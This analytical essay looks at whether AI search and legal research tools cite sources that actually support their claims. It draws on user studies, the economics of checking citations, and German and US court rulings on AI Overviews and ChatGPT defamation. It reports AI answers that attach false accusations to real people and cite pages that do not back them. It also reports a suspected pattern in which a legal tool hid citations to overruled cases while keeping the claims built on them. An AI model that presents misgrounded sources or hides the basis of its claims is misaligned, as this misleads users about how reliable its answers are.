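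Some studies find more clicking than Pew did. In a user-experience study described in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, 7.4% of desktop users clicked links inside the overview. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, which should have encouraged checking. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate (moving the mouse over a reference to see a preview) of about 22%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references.

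People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time. This may well be true, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can honestly say so, and many check by searching elsewhere instead of opening the citations. But readers won't leave a provider over a bad citation they never opened.

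### What an unopened link does to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five, and the cited pages were either ones Google returned for the answer or ones that had come up for somebody else's question.

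Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but of their findings this one has the least support. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the 0.13-point gain has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they treated ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people. The penalty for random citations is better supported, and it suggests some participants could tell that something was wrong.

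Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less. The researchers expected this because they thought people monitor what they don't trust, so the low trust may have come before the check. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less. If that held for real products, a reader could discover an irrelevant link and go on using the service as before. But there were few such checks, and a web address reveals much less than the page does.

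A much larger experiment also found that links raise trust, but by less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with links and others saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

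Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. When the researchers had replaced one of an answer's links with a bad one, trust in that answer was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Participants clicked most and spent longest on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad link had no detectable effect.

Li and Aral's data support the claim that people didn't react to one bad link among good ones, which is narrower than their conclusion that links induce trust even when they are invented or broken. The test is still realistic, since most AI answers mix good and bad citations. But five of the seven altered answers had a broken link, and only two had a working link to an irrelevant page. The audits discussed earlier found that commercial products seldom have broken links and often cite pages that don't contain the claim.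 For the two irrelevant links, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of trust as large as the whole gain from having links.

In the same experiment, another group saw answers with green highlighting on statements with valid references and orange on claims with conflicting evidence online. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, nearly twice as much as links raised it. A provider that marks doubtful claims may therefore seem less trustworthy than a rival that gives every claim a link.

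The loss of trust may depend on which claims the provider marks. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. Li and Aral describe both versions as reducing trust. But if participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version accounts for nearly all of the loss, and marking both supported and doubtful claims barely reduced trust.

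All these effects are small, and they may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 people rated chatbot answers with various signs of reliability, including sources. The signs had a small effect on people's first impressions, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. So users respond to errors in the answer when they find out about them. This gives a provider a market reason to make its answers correct, but a much weaker one to make sure the cited pages support them.

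### Which answers people choose

Trust ratings don't show which product people would pick. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected people's choices between real answers. Visitors to its website ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side and vote for the better one. The site gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, *s*, and estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. With a term added for some feature of the answers, such as the number of citations, that chance is

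*P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))*,

where *d* is the difference between the two answers in that feature, on a normalised scale, and *β* shows how much the feature matters. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. If two systems are equally strong and one answer is ahead by one unit on this scale, it wins about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, and each corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

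These are correlations, and they may arise because people like detail. Users also preferred longer answers (0.334), and an answer with more claims will usually have more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group also includes citations to loosely related pages, which a user might reasonably find useful. Still, the votes show no sign that people rewarded citations that supported the claims, which fits Liu and colleagues' 2023 finding that the answers people found most helpful had the least precise citations.

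Votes like these can influence products directly. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using them to train automated judges of answer quality, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether the citations support the claims. If a developer left out the objective measures and trained its system to please such a judge, it could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

### What the market pays for

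These findings suggest that a link somewhat increases trust among everyone who sees it, whether or not the page supports the text, and that support increases trust further only among readers who open the page and notice what it contains. If few readers do, AI companies benefit from adding links but benefit much less from checking them.

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer whose citation doesn't support it. If 1% open the cited page, and one in three of those ten people notices the mismatch, about three readers detect it. One in three is a guess and may be too high, given how little Li and Aral's participants reacted to bad links.

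Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 readers come back because the answer has a link, and that all three who notice the mismatch leave for good. The provider still has 17 more readers than if it had shown no link. If it had checked the citation, it would have kept the three who left.

The value of checking every answer is then the product of four quantities: the share of answers with a bad citation, the share of readers who open it, the share of those who notice, and the provider's loss when one does. If 30% of answers have a bad citation and losing a reader costs $1, that is

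*0.3 × 0.01 × 1/3 × $1 = $0.001*.

So a provider would profit from checking an answer only if the check cost less than a tenth of a cent. Very cheap software might meet that price, but a thorough check probably wouldn't. The price also depends on the click rate. At the 7.4% in the user-experience study, about 25 of the 1,000 readers would detect the mismatch. That is more than the 20 the link had won over, so the provider would do better to show no link than a bad one.

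### Can a few checkers protect everyone?

The best reply is that most customers never need to check. Few shoppers weigh their flour, but if the bags were light, someone would notice and tell others. The shop can't tell which shoppers will weigh theirs, so it has to sell everyone a full bag. Similarly, three detections per 1,000 readers may be enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially if a journalist makes one of them.

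Publicity can make detections much more costly for the provider. Suppose one detection in 10,000 leads to a news story that costs the provider $100,000 in lost business. This adds $10 to the average cost of a detection and raises the value of a check from $0.001 to $0.011, enough to pay for much better software. So a low click rate doesn't by itself prove that the market fails.

But everyone who buys the flour gets much the same bag, whereas an AI system may write a new answer each time somebody asks. Li and Aral wanted their experiment to show how many users had found an answer helpful, as shopping sites do with reviews, but considered this unrealistic because "every response is unique". They used ratings of the topic instead, reasoning that answers to the same question are at least similar. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) is mainly about this variation between runs. Ouyang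 and Narechania asked each chatbot the same questions five more times in new conversations, and the number of references from DeepSeek, for example, varied between repeats. Claude gave exactly ten every time, which they attribute to a fixed setting. A fixed number can't reflect how many sources a given answer needs, even though it makes the display look consistent.

Two versions of the example illustrate why variation matters. In one, the provider stores a single answer and shows it to all 1,000 readers. In the other, it writes a new answer for each reader, and the answers contain 100 different bad citations, each seen by ten people.

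| | One stored answer | New answers with 100 different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who see a given error | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected number who open that citation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected number who notice that error | About 3 | About 0.03 |
| Errors that at least one reader notices | Almost certainly the only one | About 3 of 100 |

In both versions, about three people notice a mismatch. With the stored answer, all three find the same error, so they can confirm each other's complaints, and one correction protects all later readers. With new answers, they probably find three different errors, since the chance that any two of them find the same one is about 3%. If one of them complains and someone else repeats the search, the error may be gone. Correcting those three errors would leave about 97 that nobody has noticed.

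Real products probably fall between the two versions. Some errors will recur because the same misleading page ranks highly every time, and a provider that reuses stored answers for common questions is closer to the first version. Rare questions are closer to the second, and only one reader may have the chance to notice a mistake.

An auditor can estimate the overall error rate from a random sample, however much the answers vary. So the few people who protect everyone else would have to be auditors, not ordinary readers who happen to click on a source. Several such audits now exist, including the one for the *New York Times*, but nobody seems to have measured whether users left a product after reading about its audit results.

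The comparison with the supermarket also fails because it depends on the seller not knowing who checks, and an AI provider often could know. A search company records clicks, so it can see which users tend to open sources. It could run its careful checks only for those users and save money on everyone else, though there is no evidence that any company does this.

The low click rate also weakens Google's argument in the Munich case that users can check AI Overviews for themselves.

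### Professional buyers

A company that buys an AI search tool for its staff is in a better position than a single reader, because it can run a trial before it signs a contract, and one test covers thousands of later answers. If the cited pages supported 80% of claims in one product and 60% in another, a buyer who checked 200 random citations from each could easily tell which was better. At five minutes a citation, this would take about 33 hours, which is little for a large firm but far too long for someone looking up a pharmacy's closing time. Some firms have the skills to run such a test, as Onweller and colleagues' audit at PwC shows.

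Professionals may also be less impressed by links. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who didn't work in technology. But graduates and technology workers trusted AI answers more to begin with, so they may be no more inclined than others to check them.

The person who tests a product is often not the one who uses it. A purchasing team may check the citations carefully once, and staff may then assume that the checking has been done. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* similarly said she would assume that a chatbot labelled as very confident had "double-checked". A purchasing team can also test the wrong thing. If it requires only that a product cite its sources, any product with citations will pass, however often the sources fail to support the claims. Some buyers may also rely on what the vendor tells them,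 as law firms have done.

There seems to be no published study of how many firms test an AI product's citations before they buy it, or of whether they switch products when the results are bad. Professional buyers can check citations more easily than consumers can, but whether they do is unknown.

Even if firms do test the product, consumers benefit only if they get the same one. A provider can sell firms a version with thorough checks and leave those checks out of the free version, because free users bring in less money. The firms' tests would then protect only their own staff.

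## Do courts give credit for a link, or only for a check?

If readers and buyers rarely penalise a provider for bad citations, more depends on how courts treat them. In the earlier break-even example, a court that gave credit for links halved what a check was worth to the provider. Two German courts considered Google's links within four days of each other in 2026, and the links helped Google in Berlin but not in Munich.

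### The Munich publisher and the scam warning

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to the name of the publishing business Verlagshaus24. People who accepted the suggestion could get an AI Overview that said the business was known for dubious practices. According to the 28 May judgment of the regional court LG München I (2026), the overview linked the publisher to other companies and to "subscription traps", described how the supposed scam worked and gave advice on dealing with it. Six days later, a second overview accused the publisher of billing customers for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. The publisher sells books and magazines, and the court accepted its sworn evidence that it had no connection to the other companies.

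The first source listed in both overviews was a law firm's article warning about someone else. The article didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary GeraMond, which joined the suit, and none of the other links connected either company to the warning. Anyone who read the article could have discovered that the citation was incorrect.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, the search still produced much the same accusations. Google next wrote on 24 February, asking for more information. At some point the wording changed, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

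In court, Google asked for the protection that German law gives search engines. A search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. Although its own overview had stated as fact that the publishers were connected to the other companies, Google said it had no way of knowing whether they were, so the complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation.

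The judges refused the protection because they regarded the overviews as Google's own statements. Google's system had answered the question with a "yes", organised the material under its own headings and added recommendations. Above all, in their view, it had made accusations that appeared in none of the search results. They also thought the usual reasons for sparing search engines didn't apply, because ordinary search results already make the web usable without AI Overviews.

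### Why the links were no defence

Google argued that a sensible user would see the links, understand that the content came from other websites and know to check it. The judges answered that the overview went beyond the linked websites, so the links couldn't show that the accusation was somebody else's. They added that even if readers could have disproved the accusation by opening the links, that doesn't normally free anyone from liability for a false statement.

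The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The comparison seems fair, since people seldom open the sources of an AI answer. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing it.

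The judges also remarked that the overview carried no hint that it might be unreliable, which gave readers no reason to check. The ruling doesn't establish that a warning would have changed the outcome, and the comment about usefulness suggests that the judges would have been sceptical of one.

LG München I put more weight on checking. The judges wrote that Google could have examined the overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it was based on. Auditors use a similar test for citation correctness, and the comparison would have caught the worst accusation here. But for two reasons, the ruling doesn't simply reward a provider whose citations are correct.

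Support from a source may not be enough. The judges also prohibited other accusations that may have come from unhappy customers' reviews, such as demanding payment from customers who had already paid. German law required Google to show that such damaging statements were true, and it couldn't do that with anonymous reviews. Google also hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked the statements at all. A citation checker would approve a sentence that accurately reported a false review, so a provider that wanted to avoid liability in Munich would also need to judge the quality of the source.

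A check also wouldn't have protected Google if the false statement had still appeared, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which German courts can grant without proof of fault. As under strict product liability, taking care helps the provider only if it prevents the error.

Finally, Google argued that the overview had already changed. The judges accepted that it had, but Google hadn't made a promise, backed by a penalty, that the accusations wouldn't return, and its own description of the system didn't rule that out. The variability that makes errors hard for readers to report thus weakened Google's case. Each further violation could cost it up to €250,000. The publishers didn't win everything, because they hadn't disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and another statement they complained about wasn't in either overview.

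### The duty to check after a complaint

The Munich judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anybody complains or only after. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. They did reject the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations, because Google can compare its text with the sources without contacting the people who wrote them. If Google didn't have to make that comparison, the victims might have nobody to sue, since the linked websites never made the accusation.

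The law firm Grünecker's commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search engines than the question of whose statement an overview is. Meeting the duty could also cost a provider less than being liable for overviews as its own statements. If a provider gave a billion answers, 30% of them contained a bad citation, and 10,000 of those drew a complaint, investigating every complaint perfectly would fix about 0.003% of the answers with bad citations. A duty to check that begins with a complaint protects people who find out what an AI system says about them, but it does very little for a reader who is given a wrong tax deadline.

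The regional court in Aachen applied the duty on 24 September 2026, in a case about Google's conversational AI Mode. A doctor had left his post as head of a university clinic that summer. In late August a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and the German word for "suspension". According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), AI Mode described him as a convicted sex offender who had harassed his secretary on a business trip and left with a six-figure settlement. The events concerned a different former employee of the clinic. AI Mode linked to newspaper articles as sources, but none of them named the doctor.

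The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer in September also had no effect. The court prohibited the statements less than four weeks after his first complaint, and according to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, it did so without hearing Google first. It followed the Munich court in treating the answers as new statements for which Google was responsible.

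The Aachen judges, quoted in Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), said Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, whose answer would have been that the statements were false. This check would cost almost nothing and resembles the automatic follow-up question that Volokh proposed.

This check is also weaker than the comparison suggested in Munich, because a model given only the objection may accept it whether or not it is justified. In Aachen, accepting it would have produced the right result, but if a real offender sent the same letter, a provider relying on this check could delete a true report. Reading the linked articles would have distinguished the two cases, because the real offender's name would presumably be in them. A court that wanted grounding would ask whether the provider had opened the sources.

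Both rulings give providers a reason to run a proper complaints process, and lawyers have started recommending one. Pfitzer advises companies that offer AI answers to have a working procedure for checking and deletion. Grünecker also recommends tracing answers to their sources and preventing inaccurate attribution, but it says the main challenge is showing that appropriate review and correction mechanisms are in place. Legal endogeneity in employment law grew from this sort of advice. So far the judges haven't deferred to such procedures. In the Munich case, Google had an online form, and the judges asked what Google had done with the complaint.

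### Berlin and the perfume imitations

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a claim against Google by a company from a perfume group. When people asked for "scent twins" of its perfumes, AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trade marks to advertise the imitations.

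To win, the claimant had to show that Google itself used the marks. Under EU trade mark law, a company uses a mark if it actively controls how the mark appears and makes it part of its own commercial communication. An online marketplace that merely lets its customers display a mark usually doesn't use it. The EU's highest court had already held that Google doesn't use a mark by selling it to advertisers as a search keyword.

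The Berlin judges thought an ordinary, reasonably attentive user would see the AI texts as a new format for search results. They inferred this from the many links in the texts, the previews beside them and, for AI Overviews, the position above the ordinary results. They concluded that Google wasn't presenting the content as its own and didn't need a disclaimer saying so. They also found that Google didn't control the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

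This is the clearest credit for links in any of the rulings. The judges didn't examine whether the links supported the sentences, and had little reason to, because the company wasn't complaining about a false statement. They also said users would understand the texts the same way even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its sources. So the links helped show what kind of service Google was offering, but Google might have won with fewer of them.

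### Can the two rulings be reconciled?

*KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, calls the rulings "not necessarily contradictory" because the Munich overview went beyond its sources and the Berlin texts mostly didn't. It says the Berlin court found that a link backed each statement, but the judgment contains no such finding. The court describes the linked pages as where users can find the summarised information, which is a description of the product, not the result of a check.

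The outcomes are compatible because someone can be responsible for a false accusation without having used a trade mark. The Berlin claimant had also told the court that its case wasn't about Google's failure to act on a complaint, so the court did not consider the duty that mattered in Munich and Aachen.

The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both considered the same kind of product and asked whether an ordinary user would think Google had made the content its own. LG München I held that Google must answer for what the algorithms produce because only Google influences them, while LG Berlin II held that Google has no decisive influence on the content. The Munich court saw a summary in Google's own words and structure as already pointing to responsibility, and that description would fit the Berlin texts too.

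One way to combine the Munich and Berlin decisions would be to treat a claim as somebody else's if the linked page contains it, and as Google's if it doesn't. That rule would make correct citations legally valuable. It fits the Munich judges' emphasis on accusations missing from the sources. But it doesn't fit their decision on the customer reviews, where they held Google responsible for rewording what other people may have written, or the Berlin judges' remark that explicit references to sources weren't necessary. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

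In a smaller German case, a Frankfurt court dismissed an application by plastic surgeons in September 2025 because an overview about penis enlargement was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land. The judges thought it entirely possible that a false overview could be unlawful obstruction under competition law. The surgeons' interest was commercial, so an error need not insult anyone to create a legal risk, but it must still harm someone with money at stake.

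Google said it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal, in a statement quoted by Xpert.Digital. There seems to be no public record of an appeal decision, or confirmation that Google filed an appeal. Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, *Germany*, listed the injunction as in force in the summer. Munich's higher regional court would hear an appeal. The Munich, Berlin and Aachen cases all concern preliminary injunctions, which can't reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the disagreement among the courts may last until somebody brings a full lawsuit.

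### Disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known American ruling is about a warning. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when Riehl persisted, it produced a summary accusing a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. The real complaint didn't involve Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

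The judge gave three reasons, each enough to decide the case. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI had warned about mistakes, ChatGPT had said it couldn't open the link, and Riehl had access to the complaint himself. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had suffered no loss, because Riehl soon established that the story was false and never published it.

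The warnings therefore counted in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI would have won without them. The situation was also unusual, because Riehl had the real document, doubted the answer and checked it. The Munich judges had in mind a reader who glances at an overview and believes it. For such a reader, an American court might give a general warning about errors much less weight, especially if the answer listed sources and so looked already checked.

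On fault, the judge considered OpenAI's evidence that it had worked hard to reduce invented answers. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued in effect that releasing a product capable of such errors was careless. The judge thought accepting that argument would mean liability without fault. A plaintiff could do better by naming a specific precaution, as Volokh recommends. When an answer has citations, an obvious one is to compare the accusation with the cited page. The judge didn't decide whether omitting that comparison would be negligent.

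Complaints also mattered a little, because Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, and under Georgia law that ruled out punitive damages. The prompt complaint that the law firms advise in Germany would also strengthen a plaintiff's position in Georgia.

### When the citation is part of the accusation

In three American suits against Google, the plaintiffs allege that sources made a false answer more convincing. No court has confirmed these allegations.

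Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots cited invented sources for false accusations against him, and that Google failed to fix the problem after he contacted it. Google has said that his results came from misuse of tools meant for developers, and objected that he hadn't identified anyone who was misled. A Delaware court let his suit proceed on 24 July 2026, but it considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. It did not decide whether the chatbots' sources count for or against Google.

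Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued over an AI Overview that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders, but not Wolf River. According to the complaint, the overview linked to sources that didn't support the statement, and customers cancelled their contracts. If that is right, the mistake is similar to the one in Munich, where true reports about one company were attached to another's name. Wolf River may also find it easier to prove fault than a celebrity or an activist would, because a private plaintiff usually needs to show only negligence, while public figures must meet a higher standard.

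The plaintiff in *Keene v. Google* alleges that an overview credited Wikipedia with something Wikipedia didn't say. Such an answer makes two claims, one about the person and one about what Wikipedia says, and software could test the second against a single page. Citing Wikipedia may also increase the damage, because readers who trust Wikipedia have less reason to doubt the answer.

These suits support the objection that a false citation may be worse for a provider than no citation, but an allegation shows only what lawyers think might persuade a court. If Google settled all three, nobody would learn whether courts accept the argument.

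### What Section 230 leaves undecided

An American provider may have a much broader defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Google can list a libellous page without being liable for the libel. The protection doesn't cover information that the service creates or develops, even in part.

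Older cases about search results strongly favoured Google. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a search preview had placed Colin O'Kroley's name beside words about indecency with a child. The words came from an unrelated case in the same list, and the preview had left out the text between the two. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened somebody else's text, even though Google had kept the preview online after O'Kroley complained. Under Section 230, then, a complaint doesn't create the duty to check that it created in Munich and Aachen.

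An AI Overview can join two unrelated facts much as that preview did, but it writes the connection out as a sentence. Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't protect a statement the model composed, because no other person provided it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though his remark wasn't a ruling. A provider can argue, however, that a model's summary of retrieved pages is a more elaborate search preview. *Walters* wasn't decided on that question, and no American appeals court seems to have settled it for AI answers.

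The answer could matter more to citations than any single defamation case, and it need not be all or nothing. Courts could draw the line in at least three places:

| If Section 230 protects | A provider would gain most from |
|---|---|
| Any answer built from retrieved pages | Retrieving pages and showing that it did so |
| Only claims that the retrieved pages contain | Checking each claim against the pages |
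| No text that a model composed | Avoiding false statements, or quoting pages directly |

Under the first rule, links would be strong evidence for immunity, whatever the linked pages said. The example of a court that gives credit for links would then understate the problem, because the credit could remove nearly all of the provider's liability. Under the second rule, immunity would depend on whether the citations were correct, so a provider could justify spending a good deal on getting them right.

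Answers could still be false under the second rule. If a page falsely alleged that a builder had paid bribes, a provider would be immune if it repeated the allegation accurately, but might not be if it changed "alleged" to "proved". That division of responsibility is reasonable, since the builder could still sue the page's author. In Munich, by contrast, Google was liable for the reworded customer reviews. A global provider could therefore satisfy the American rule with a citation checker and still lose in Germany.

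### Does the EU's product liability law cover answers?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but that leaves open whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, state that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A provider will presumably argue that an AI answer is information too.

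It can also point to a 2021 ruling under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper, *Kronen Zeitung*, had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured and sued the publisher. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the paper as a physical object.

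The argument on the other side is that producing answers is what an AI system is for, whereas a newspaper is still a sound newspaper if one column is wrong. If medical software calculates ten times the correct dose, it would be odd to say that the software worked, even though the number on the screen is information. A chatbot that gave the same dose in a sentence seems to have failed in the same way. An AI system also generates its answer while the customer is using it, whereas an e-book's author writes the text before anybody buys the file. Both readings are plausible, and national courts will probably have to ask the Court of Justice to choose between them.

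Even on the broader reading, the directive would not cover most errors. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not harm to reputation or lost money, so the publishers in Munich couldn't have used it.

For the errors it does cover, warnings would help providers less than they did in *Walters*. The test is how safe the public is entitled to expect the product to be, and under the recitals a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Links could still help, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. That gives a provider a new chance to argue that the reader should have opened the source, though the low click rates weaken that argument here too.

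The directive also makes records useful. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the provider doesn't comply. A company that logged which claims it checked and what it found would have evidence to disclose. The records could also be used against the company if they showed that the check had flagged the dangerous sentence and the system had published it anyway.

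### What each ruling rewards

Starbuck's case has no place in this comparison yet, because the court has decided only that it may proceed.

| Ruling | Links | Disclaimers | Response to complaints | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, May 2026 | No defence | The overview had none; their effect remains open | Failure to check after two complaints counted against Google | Possible, and Google showed none |
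| Berlin, June 2026 | Helped show that the texts summarised other people's pages | Unnecessary | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Aachen, September 2026 | Gave Google no protection | No sign that they helped | Two refusals counted against Google | Expected after a complaint, even if only by asking the AI |
| *Walters*, May 2025 | Not at issue | Helped OpenAI | Walters asked for no correction, which limited what he could claim | General work on errors helped OpenAI |

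Only the Berlin court gave credit for links, in a trade mark case where nobody said the answers were false. In the two German cases about false accusations, the links pointed to pages that didn't support the accusations, and Google lost both. This is evidence against the prediction that courts will defer to the display of links, at least when a judge can settle the dispute by reading a page. It also matches the pattern Edelman and her colleagues found in employment cases.

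*Walters* fits the pessimistic view better. The judge had to decide whether OpenAI had taken enough care, and the evidence was technical and came largely from OpenAI. The judge found OpenAI's general efforts sufficient because Walters had proposed no standard to compare them with. If negligence becomes the usual ground for suing over AI answers in the United States, the outcome may depend on whether plaintiffs bring an expert who can say how often simply comparing the answer with the cited page would have caught the kind of error at issue.

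A provider that read only these four rulings would probably answer complaints faster and check statements about named people and companies before publishing them. It would have little reason to change the health answers in Agnoli and colleagues' audit. Those answers contain no accusations, so nobody is likely to find a mistake by searching for their own name and report it to Google.

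## Legal research: a test where liability is strong

A lawyer who files a false citation runs a more direct risk than a search company that displays one. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The other side pays someone to look for mistakes, the judge can look up every case, and the signer can lose money or the right to practise over a false citation. Vendors also market legal research tools as reliable. If legal responsibility improves citations anywhere, it should improve them in legal research.

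### Testing the tools lawyers buy

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three tools that retrieve legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, sold by LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both sold by Thomson Reuters. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85%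 of a sample of 48 answers.

Magesh and colleagues graded wrong answers separately from badly sourced ones. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "no" is *incorrect*. "Yes" is correct, but it is *misgrounded* if the tool cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning that doesn't support the answer. The researchers counted both kinds of error as hallucinations. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

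| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded | Incorrect or misgrounded, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it often gave no usable answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake.

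All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions, and their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison is weak evidence about liability, because GPT-4 had no documents to work from.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented an overruled decision as good law and cited the case that overruled it. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real opinion by a different judge.

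One pattern in Westlaw's answers resembles the post-rationalisation described earlier. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. In the 2024 preprint of the study, the researchers suspect that Westlaw added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that its database had flagged as bad law. If so, the software kept claims based on bad law but left out the citations that could have alerted a lawyer to the problem.

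### What "hallucination-free" promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". The LexisNexis claim could be true in a narrow sense, as a guarantee of the citation display, since its links did mostly lead to real documents. But as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would also satisfy it.

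Both vendors disputed the results. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement carried by infoDOCKET, the company replied that this product wasn't meant for research into cases and statutes. The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, which was meant for that research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without saying that he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which they hadn't tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest error rate of the three tools.

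LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that its own data suggested a much lower rate. Thomson Reuters said AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer. It also said the study included types of question its customers rarely ask.

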